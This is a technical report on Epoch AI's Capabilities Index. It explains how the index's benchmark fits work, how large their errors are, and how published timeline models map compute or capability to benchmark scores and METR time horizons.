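A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Capability and difficulty share a scale, so it is possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The logits of those scores are 2.2 and −1.4, so the new benchmark is 3.6 units harder. Model B scores 60% on the new benchmark, a logit of 0.4, which puts it 4.0 units above the old benchmark's difficulty. Model B should score about 98% on the old benchmark, even if nobody has tested it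 there. The real fit makes these comparisons for all models and benchmarks at once.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
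| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the equation. The logits of 20% and 80% are −1.39 and 1.39, so the distance between them in ECI points is 2.77 divided by the slope. The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate the best models would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. Fast and slow progress are therefore easier to tell apart on ARC-AGI, but only for about a year.

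To use the equation, a forecaster also has to know how Epoch AI prepares the scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports totals of 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing gives 0 and the highest achievable score gives 1. For example, it had found errors in 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, so it treated 60% as the maximum. A predicted value of 0.5 on that benchmark corresponds to a published score of 30%.

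Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across settings, such as the amount of reasoning. The setting can make a large difference. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% without extended reasoning and 78% with it. A prediction from today's index will be close to the second number, so it will be too high for a developer or evaluator who runs the model with less reasoning.

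### How far scores scatter around the curve

Epoch AI has published the scores behind an earlier version of the index, which still gave each setting its own ECI. Seven models in that data with a score on OTIS Mock AIME have an ECI between 136.2 and 136.9, so the equation gives them nearly the same expected score on that benchmark.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 136.2 | 22% |
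| Claude Sonnet 4, no extended reasoning | 136.3 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 136.2 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 38% |
| o1-mini, high reasoning | 136.8 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 136.4 | 51% |

The scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The two reasoning models score highest and the two Claude models lowest, so the pattern isn't random. The gaps can be wider on older benchmarks. Falcon-40B and the far smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both had an ECI of about 104, but Falcon scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 66%.

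### The Bayesian version

On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced a new way of calculating the index. Epoch AI's *Publications* describes the new method as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues had earlier found the single set of values that fitted best. They drew error bars by checking how far they could move one value before the fit became 5% worse, so the bars don't correspond to any particular probability.

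The new version keeps the equation but produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% probability that the capability lies in this interval. Each set includes a capability for every model, so the share of sets in which one model is above another is the probability that it is more capable.

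Epoch AI's new version also describes how scores scatter around the curve. It assumes that they follow a beta distribution, which can take only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation is

2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level, which the fit estimates from the data. With σ_b at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and under 3 points at 98%. The value 0.1 is the centre of Epoch AI's starting assumption for a typical benchmark, and it agrees well with the scatter in the table above.

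Unlike a 98th-percentile curve, the beta distribution gives a probability for every possible score. If the expected score is 75% and σ_b is 0.1, the probability of a score of 80% or more is 0.31. Near the middle of the curve, 10 points is about 0.4 logits, compared with 1.85 logits in the invented example at the start of the report. If the forecaster already knows the model's capability, predicting its score may therefore add much less error than that example assumed.

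After the fit, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two anchors therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Errors in fitting the anchors instead shift the other models' scores. If the fit placed GPT-5 too high and exaggerated the gap between the anchors by 5%, a model that belonged at 170 would appear at 168.

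### The current leaders and the width of the intervals

As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores. Epoch AI had tested them and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A high ECI shows that a model does well on benchmarks, but a timeline model that predicts the automation of whole jobs needs further evidence linking benchmark performance to that automation.

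The intervals around leading models have usually been several points wide. The intervals below all predate the Bayesian version and come from Epoch AI, with the one for Gemini 3 Pro taken from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
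| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

The interval for Gemini 3 Pro covers about half a year of progress at 14 points a year. With the slopes and difficulty in Epoch AI's worked example, it corresponds to an expected score of 78% to 94% on ARC-AGI, or 62% to 74% on WeirdML. The interval extends further up than down because a very capable model gets close to full marks on many tests, leaving few results that could rule out higher capability.

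ECI values can also change after a model's release. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results for some models can slightly shift the values of others. A forecaster who wants to check a prediction later should save the version of the index used to make it.

### How well one number predicts scores

The best published evidence on fit comes from Ho and colleagues' original scale, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, an average of about seven benchmarks per model. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

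An R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is 54% as large as the standard deviation of the scores. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, predictions will typically miss by 13 or 14. This is good for a formula with one number per model. But the R² measures fit to existing data, because each model's capability estimate was computed from the same scores it was then used to predict. Errors would be larger on a benchmark left out of the estimate.

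The errors also differ by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Google's models had the opposite strengths to Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which the second principal component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. The pattern has lasted, judging by a May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* titled "Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math".

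Because of these differences, averaging over several benchmarks may not reduce the error much. If a forecaster predicts five programming scores for a new Claude model from its general ECI, all five predictions will probably be too low. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Using the index for the relevant field should help where the model has enough results in that field.

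Some developers also train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. A forecaster who fits the relation between compute and ECI to open models, because their compute is known, could therefore get biased predictions for closed models.

The scale also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. This happens because the fit uses overall benchmark scores, whereas Truong and colleagues use answers to individual questions.

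### Using more than one number

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) gives each model four ability scores instead of one. It labels them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The data also include human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-ability version.

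Part of that improvement comes from including people. Most people find ARC-AGI easy but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. The improvement is probably smaller when predicting one AI model's score from other AI models' scores.

The larger problem is a lack of data. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the same fit produced different sets of abilities. The researchers got consistent sets only after they added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last.

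The second assumption is reasonable, but it is awkward for testing timelines. A new model with few results will get a high estimate partly because the researchers assumed progress. A forecaster who treats that estimate as evidence of progress is counting the assumption as data. The ECI avoids this problem because it does not use release dates. For most predictions, the single index is still the safer choice, with a wider error margin for models or benchmarks known to be unusual.

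### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Timeline tests often use new, difficult benchmarks, on which every existing model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their scale somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the sigmoid.

When scores are near zero, a small error in one of them can raise a benchmark's estimated difficulty far more than an equal error in the other direction would lower it. For example, if models with ECIs of 145 and 150 score 1% and 2% on a hypothetical benchmark, the sigmoid through those two points has a slope of 0.14 and a difficulty of 178. If the stronger model had scored 3%, the slope would have been 0.22 and the difficulty 166, which is 12 points lower. As the stronger model's score falls from 2% toward 1%, the estimated difficulty rises without limit. At 1%, the slope is zero and no finite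 difficulty fits.

Now suppose the true difficulty is 166 and a developer releases a model with an ECI of 160. The forecaster who estimated 178 expects a score of 8%, but the model gets 22%. The forecast was too low because the forecaster's estimate of the benchmark was wrong, and the model is no more capable than its ECI implied. But someone could mistake the higher score for a jump in capabilities, or for a sign that the new model is especially good at this kind of problem. A person who used this score to compare timeline hypotheses would move too far towards short timelines.

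The Bayesian version can represent this uncertainty with a wide distribution for the benchmark's difficulty, but it can't replace the missing high scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 0.1 and 0.9, which removes models whose capability can't be estimated from the data but doesn't remove benchmarks that are too hard for every model. Until a few models have scored well above zero on a benchmark, a forecaster should predict scores using the whole distribution of its difficulty instead of the average.

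### The missing step from compute to capability

Ruan and colleagues relate capability to compute with a line for each model family, but Epoch AI estimates the ECI from benchmark scores alone, with no assumption about how capability depends on compute, release date or developer. This is an advantage when testing whether capability rises with compute, because the answer isn't built into the scale. However, a forecaster has to convert the effective compute from a timeline model into an ECI value before using the equation to predict a benchmark score.

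That conversion probably produces most of the error. Suppose a forecaster's predictions of a future model's ECI have errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, which is about five months of progress at the frontier. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so this adds an error of 1.26 logits, about three times the typical benchmark's scatter of 0.4 logits. On WeirdML it adds 0.48 logits. ARC-AGI's steep slope helps it separate fast from slow progress but also magnifies any error in the predicted ECI.

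## The mappings used in published timeline work

Few timeline forecasters have published a function that turns compute into a score or a capability level. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used GPT-3's results to estimate how much compute a model would need to score close to the maximum on the benchmarks of the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicted METR's time horizon from effective compute. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model converts effective compute into an ECI score.

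| Mapping | Input | Function | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | Parameters and training tokens, converted to loss | Straight line or sigmoid in log loss | Average score on GPT-3's benchmarks | Depends on scaling laws that soon changed |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Effective compute | Straight line in its logarithm | ECI | Slope depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress |
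| Whitfill and colleagues | Effective compute | Power law | METR's 50% time horizon | Assumes that research labour never drives algorithmic progress |

### GPT-3's scores and Cotra's estimate

OpenAI had published results for eight GPT-3 models of different sizes on benchmarks in 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden rescaled each score so that random guessing gave 0 and the best achievable result gave 1. Where a human score was available, he set the maximum about 5% above it, and for translation he guessed the maximum. He then gave every category equal weight, because arithmetic had ten benchmarks and the sudden rise in their scores would otherwise have dominated the average.

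He plotted scores against the logarithm of loss rather than model size, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens. That is far too many for the small models, so they did unusually well for their size, and a plot against size would have understated the benefit of scaling. He fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, but too few models were past the midpoint to tell where the curves would bend. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the sigmoids to be, if anything, slightly too pessimistic.

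To convert loss into compute, Finnveden used scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published the same year. These laws contradict each other at around a trillion parameters. Beyond that size, the law for the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss predicts less compute than it would take to train on the required data even once. Finnveden used the law based on parameters and data, and assumed that future models would be trained on each token once. Under that law, tokens grow as N^0.74 and compute as N^1.74, where N is the number of parameters, so 10,000 times more compute is enough to train a model about 200 times larger.

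He concluded that near-maximal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought an increase of five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough. He lowered that estimate by perhaps one order of magnitude to account for both better software and problems such as a shortage of data.

To connect this to transformative AI, Finnveden borrowed Cotra's concept of a task's effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse at the task. (This differs from METR's time horizon.) For predicting text, it is one token, which a person processes in about a quarter of a second. For learning a new skill, it might be 100,000 times longer. Cotra assumed that a neural network needs about the same number of parameters to match people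 at short-horizon and long-horizon tasks, and that a longer horizon only increases the compute needed for training. If so, the model size at which scores on short-horizon benchmarks reach their maximum is an estimate of the size of a human-level model. Finnveden's curves got close to the maximum near Cotra's median parameter count, which he took as some evidence that her median was roughly right.

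Finnveden links benchmark scores to the final compute requirement, which Cotra's report does not do, but the link is weak. Cotra's 80% range for the parameter count ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸, and Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent concept. The benchmarks also cover only a small share of the things people can do in a quarter of a second. Even if every assumption holds, the scores constrain only the number of parameters. Training compute also grows in proportion to horizon length, so two people who agree about every benchmark score could still disagree about the requirement by a factor of 100,000 if their horizon lengths differ by that much.

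### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, first tested the curves he had fitted only to GPT-3 by adding scores from Google's PaLM. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Its average score was right on trend. Its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was above the curve, common-sense reasoning and reading were on theirs, and three other categories were below. Finnveden did not rely much on the average because the categories were weighted arbitrarily. He had also expected two years of algorithmic progress to lift PaLM above the trend. At 3x a year, PaLM should have matched a GPT-3-style model trained with nine times PaLM's compute.

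Hoffmann and colleagues' results, usually called the Chinchilla scaling laws, appeared at about the same time and moved the whole compute axis. They found that tokens should grow in proportion to parameters, not as N^0.74, and that developers who followed this rule would reach a given loss with less compute. In 2023 Finnveden redrew his graphs with their formula:

reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

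Reducible loss is the part of the loss that more parameters and data can remove. For PaLM, the parameter term is 0.04 and the data term is 0.19, so most of its reducible loss came from training on too few tokens. The formula implies that a compute-optimal model could have reached the same loss with slightly more than a quarter of PaLM's compute.

The shift is larger for bigger models, but nobody in the discussion established how large. One commenter extended lines on the published graphs and estimated that performance which had seemed to need 10²⁷ FLOP would need only 10²⁵. Finnveden replied that this ignored the contradiction in the older laws, and that the loss measurements behind the two sets of laws were hard to compare.

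The new scaling laws lowered the compute needed for high benchmark scores but raised Cotra's compute requirement. Her neural-network anchors base the number of parameters on the brain, and under the new laws a model of that size needs much more data. When Finnveden reran his copy of her calculation, the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The agreement he found in 2020 probably no longer holds, because models could now reach near-maximal scores with far fewer parameters than the brain-based estimate.

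His 2023 update also added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. According to a press leak, PaLM-2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Finnveden estimated its training compute at between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its average score was slightly above the trend at the lower figure and slightly below at the higher one. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the fitted curve on ARC-Challenge, on it for HellaSwag, and below it on WinoGrande and DROP. Its average was on trend, or slightly below if better algorithms were expected to raise scores.

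This is a good record for curves that started from eight models in one family, given that GPT-4 used nearly two orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. However, the errors on individual benchmarks went in both directions and partly cancelled out. PaLM-2 was also a very easy test, because its compute was so uncertain that it could fall on either side of the trend. The benchmarks were also nearly solved by then. Finnveden's curves reach an average of 90% with about one order of magnitude more compute and 95% with about three, so choosing 95% rather than 90% as "near-maximal" could raise a compute requirement based on them by a factor of 100.

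### ECI as a straight line

The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model replaces a fixed set of benchmarks with the ECI. It assumes that

ECI = 161 + s × log₁₀(E / E₀)

where E is effective compute, E₀ is its value in August 2026 and s is the number of ECI points per order of magnitude. The modellers set s so that the ECI currently rises by 15 points a year, which is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured. This makes s equal to 15 divided by the yearly growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude.

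The slope therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate range from about 3x to more than 16x a year. The table assumes training compute has been growing 5x a year. Its last row uses an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1 on Epoch AI's scale.

| | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 16x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute, orders of magnitude a year | 1.18 | 1.90 |
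| ECI points per order of magnitude | 12.8 | 7.9 |
| ECI after two years if both trends continue | 191 | 191 |
| ECI after two years if training compute stays flat | 173 | 180 |
| Expected score after two years if training compute stays flat | 58% | 73% |

As with a curve fitted directly to scores, the choice of rate matters only if compute departs from its past trend. Many disagreements about timelines are about such departures.

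We can also estimate the slope within the Llama families, as Ho and colleagues did on their own scale. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the 405-billion-parameter version took about 51 times as much compute as the 8-billion one. Epoch AI gives them ECIs of 129.0 and 115.4, a slope of 8.0 points per order of magnitude of compute. The slope between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models is 15.2. If compute grows 5x a year, the first slope implies algorithmic progress of 15x a year and the second about 2x. Neither slope is precise. The 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model's ECI runs from 104 to 121, which alone allows slopes from 4 to 15.

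The 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 all lie within about 2 points of a line that rises 14 points a year. But compute and algorithms both improved throughout, so we can't tell from this steady trend how much each contributed. The current rate also doesn't apply to earlier years. Extending 15 points a year back to March 2023 gives GPT-4 an ECI of about 110, but its actual value is 126. The straight line in effective compute could still be right, since the best models of 2023 and early 2024 used little more compute than GPT-4. Checking it would require a separate estimate of how fast algorithms improved in those years.

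The modellers' website now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute, partly because effective compute has no meaning until someone chooses a measure of capability. The modellers also increasingly doubt that a single quantity of training compute determines what a model can do.

Earlier versions of the calibration assumed that effective compute was growing only as fast as it would if AI gave researchers no help, an error that has since been corrected. If AI is speeding up research, that assumption underestimates the growth behind today's progress. The calibration then overestimates how much progress each order of magnitude of effective compute brings, so the model predicts the automated coder too early.

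### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

A forecast of the ECI does not give a date for the automated coder, because nobody knows what ECI such a system would have. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) set the capability requirement for an automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon. By August 2026 the modellers thought this method had serious problems. It is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how the horizon will grow. The modellers kept the method but added two others.

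The modellers give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the modellers extrapolate uplift minus 1 and, in the simplest version, assume it doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, uses a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, it would reach about 188 by then.

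That number gives a benchmark test the link it needs between the final requirement and a scale that predicts scores. But it depends on the uplift from AI, which is very hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, the average was 4x. If the starting uplift is 1.2x instead of 2x and nothing else changes, the automated coder arrives after about 33 months, at an ECI of 202.

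The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But at the time of the last survey Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's usual ECI trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. Real models can score some way off the trend, as Mythos Preview did, but the conversion from effective compute to ECI has no error term.

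In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in log effective compute, and people and AI systems divide the work between them. The modellers fit the curve to today's uplift and its growth rate, then use it to estimate the effective compute that the automated coder requires. In Kokotajlo's median case, the uplift at that point is 32x. He thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, because AI can get the same coding done in less efficient ways than people would.

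The revenue anchor assumes that the annualised revenue of the leading AI company is an exponential function of the ECI. So far revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The modellers expect this to slow and use 5x to 7x a year as their current growth rate. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, that means a tenfold rise in revenue for every 18 to 21 points. They then guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it is a less direct measure of programming ability than either of the other anchors because it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing capacity a company sets aside for customers.

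Kokotajlo found it striking that all three anchors gave him about the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the modellers acknowledge that they may have favoured values that fitted their existing views.

### Time horizon as a function of compute

Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know what happens to METR's time horizon if compute growth slows. They start with two equations:

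Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, A is the algorithmic multiplier, C is training compute and X is the compute developers use for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is standard in the economics of research. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better.

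Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to X^λ / A^β. This rate can only stay constant if A^β grows as fast as X^λ, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Both the horizon and total compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ, and it means that if compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

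The argument depends heavily on the second equation. Without it, a falling γ offset by faster algorithmic progress could have produced the same trend in the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore also checked γ directly, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. METR had not measured most of these models, so the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and ran METR's tasks on Llama, somewhat less carefully than METR normally does. Fitting a single slope to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, or 0.949 after correcting for overtraining. The slope they use is about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. This slope implies that algorithms improved about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x.

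They do not regard this as decisive, since it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top. The ECIs of the Llama 3.1 models also flatten, rising by 10.8 points per order of magnitude from 8 to 70 billion parameters but by only 4.6 from 70 to 405 billion. Overtraining of the smaller models explains part of this, but not necessarily all.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because developers make most of the progress toward them after the slowdown. For example, if growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was three years away arrives one year late, and one that was six years away arrives four years late.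 If the flattening is real, the delays are even longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

The assumption that only compute drives algorithmic progress is disputed. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a large difference, because their number and quality can rise quickly even when the supply of chips does not. Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving their successors faster and faster without more compute, but the AI Futures Model allows for one.

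The flat-compute case in the table above assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, flat compute would also slow algorithmic progress, so the ECI after two years would be lower than 173 or 180. In the AI Futures Model, automated research could push it higher. A forecaster therefore has to make an assumption about what drives algorithmic progress before predicting a score under slower compute growth.

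### Converting capability into a time horizon

Ho and colleagues' capability scale, on which the ECI is based, makes it possible to connect these mappings. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and kept the rest for validation. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85 for the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, whose capability is 1.60, and 3 hours for GPT-5, at 2.65. An R² of 0.85 leaves errors 39% as large as the spread between models. If models typically differ by a factor of 6, the formula will typically miss by a factor of 2.

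Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Of the 38 that Ho and colleagues considered, 18 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², so it predicted worse than a constant would have, even though METR's horizon is based largely on software tasks. These results are a good reason to convert from an index rather than from the single benchmark that seems most relevant.

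According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon when the ECI launched. We can use this to compare the other two mappings. With Whitfill and colleagues' slope, one doubling takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, so a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 7.5 ECI points. This is close to the 7.9 in the table for algorithmic progress of 16x a year and far from the 12.8 for 3x. At 7.5 points per tenfold increase, with the ECI rising 15 points a year and training compute growing 5x, algorithms would have to be improving about 20x a year.

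That is much faster than Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5x, mainly because their estimate uses the average trend since 2019, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Gaining five ECI points now takes four months. The comparison weakly favours the lower slope. Llama 3.1 is one of the two families behind the estimate of γ, and its ECIs gave a similar slope earlier, so the two results are not independent.

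### Does the horizon grow faster than a power law?

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* rejects the power law. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some finite level of effective compute. A power law never becomes infinite, so the paper prefers a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before.

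A small reduction in the compute needed for each successive doubling has a large effect. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes 0.66 orders of magnitude of effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies. If every later doubling takes the same amount, a horizon 1,000 times longer than today's needs 6.6 orders of magnitude. If each doubling takes 10% less than the last, it needs only 4.3, and the horizon becomes infinite at 6.6. With effective compute growing 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the 1,000-fold increase arrives almost two years earlier in the second case.

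These curves are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings of the horizon. Three doublings take 2.0 orders of magnitude of effective compute under the power law and 1.8 under the accelerating curve, a difference well within the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Faster horizon growth over time wouldn't show which curve is right either, because it would also occur under a power law if effective compute started growing faster. The within-family data, if anything, show deceleration, but those models are all far below the level at which the modellers expect the acceleration to matter.

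The argument about tasks of every length is persuasive about where the curve must end, if a very long horizon means what it seems to mean. But it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend, and a power law could be accurate until shortly before the end.

The choice also affects the conversion from the ECI. If the ECI is linear in log effective compute and the log of the horizon is linear in the ECI, then the horizon follows a power law in effective compute. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Model's ECI line and also expects the horizon to accelerate must expect Ho and colleagues' line between the ECI and the log of the horizon to bend upwards above GPT-5's score, where they had no data. METR could in principle check this with newer models, but its tasks are too short to measure the longest horizons reliably.

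## How well predicted scores have matched published scores

The best test of a compute-to-score mapping is to compare its predictions with scores that did not exist when the forecaster fitted it. Pimpale and colleagues backtested six mappings by fitting each to earlier models and checking it on later ones. They also published forecasts for January 2026, which we can now compare with the results.

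### Six routes to a score

The six mappings start from either a model's release date or its pretraining compute, corrected for overtraining. The forecaster can fit a sigmoid directly to the benchmark score, or first predict a general measure of capability and use that to predict the score. One measure is PC-1, the first principal component of the model's scores on other benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

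The two-step routes use a straight line to predict the capability measure from the input, then a sigmoid to predict the score from the capability measure. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to all the models but the line only to frontier models, because they wanted to predict the best scores. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher or, when compute is the input, if no model trained with less compute did.

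Their data covered 38 open-weight models and the six leaderboard benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues later used. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then ran an expanding-window backtest, fitting each mapping to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

They first checked how well each quantity predicts a score when that quantity's true value is known. They measured this with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. The error was 6.8 percentage points for PC-1, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date.

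They then tested the complete routes on frontier models only.

| Route to the score | RMSE from compute | RMSE from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

An RMSE of 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points. Release date was the worst predictor in the first test, but the best method in the second test started from release date.

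### Why release date can beat compute

Across all models, release date predicts benchmark scores poorly because companies release small and large models in the same month. The best models at any time have usually combined a lot of compute with the latest methods, so for these models the date reflects both. Compute alone doesn't account for improvements in methods. For example, in the backtest data, Llama-2-70B used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and scored 24% on MMLU-Pro. Nine months later, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium scored 47% with about half the compute.

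The comparison between dates and compute is not quite fair, though, because the two frontiers contain different models. Google's small Gemma-2-2b scored 25% on MMLU-Pro in mid-2024, when the best model in the data was already above 50%. That is far below the frontier by date, but the model is on the frontier by compute because no model with less compute had done better. The test of the compute routes therefore included some small, unusually efficient models that the test of the date routes left out.

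The large error for compute through Elo may have a similar cause. Users' preferences depend on style as well as ability, and a developer can improve style without much more compute. Gemma-2-9b had a higher Elo rating than Qwen1.5-110B, which was trained with more than four times as much compute, but Gemma-2-9b scored 39% on MMLU-Pro and Qwen1.5-110B scored 48%.

These results also rest on very few models. In the published MMLU-Pro scores, nine models meet the definition of the frontier by date, and only four of them are in the groups used for testing. Some test periods lasted just two months. Repeating the best MMLU-Pro score from the earlier groups would have missed those four models by 4, 7, 9 and 2 points. The same method would have produced much larger errors on MATH Level 5, where the best score rose from 7% to 38% between March and June 2024. Pimpale and colleagues don't report such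 a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much skill an error of 8.2 points represents. They acknowledge having little evidence about longer periods.

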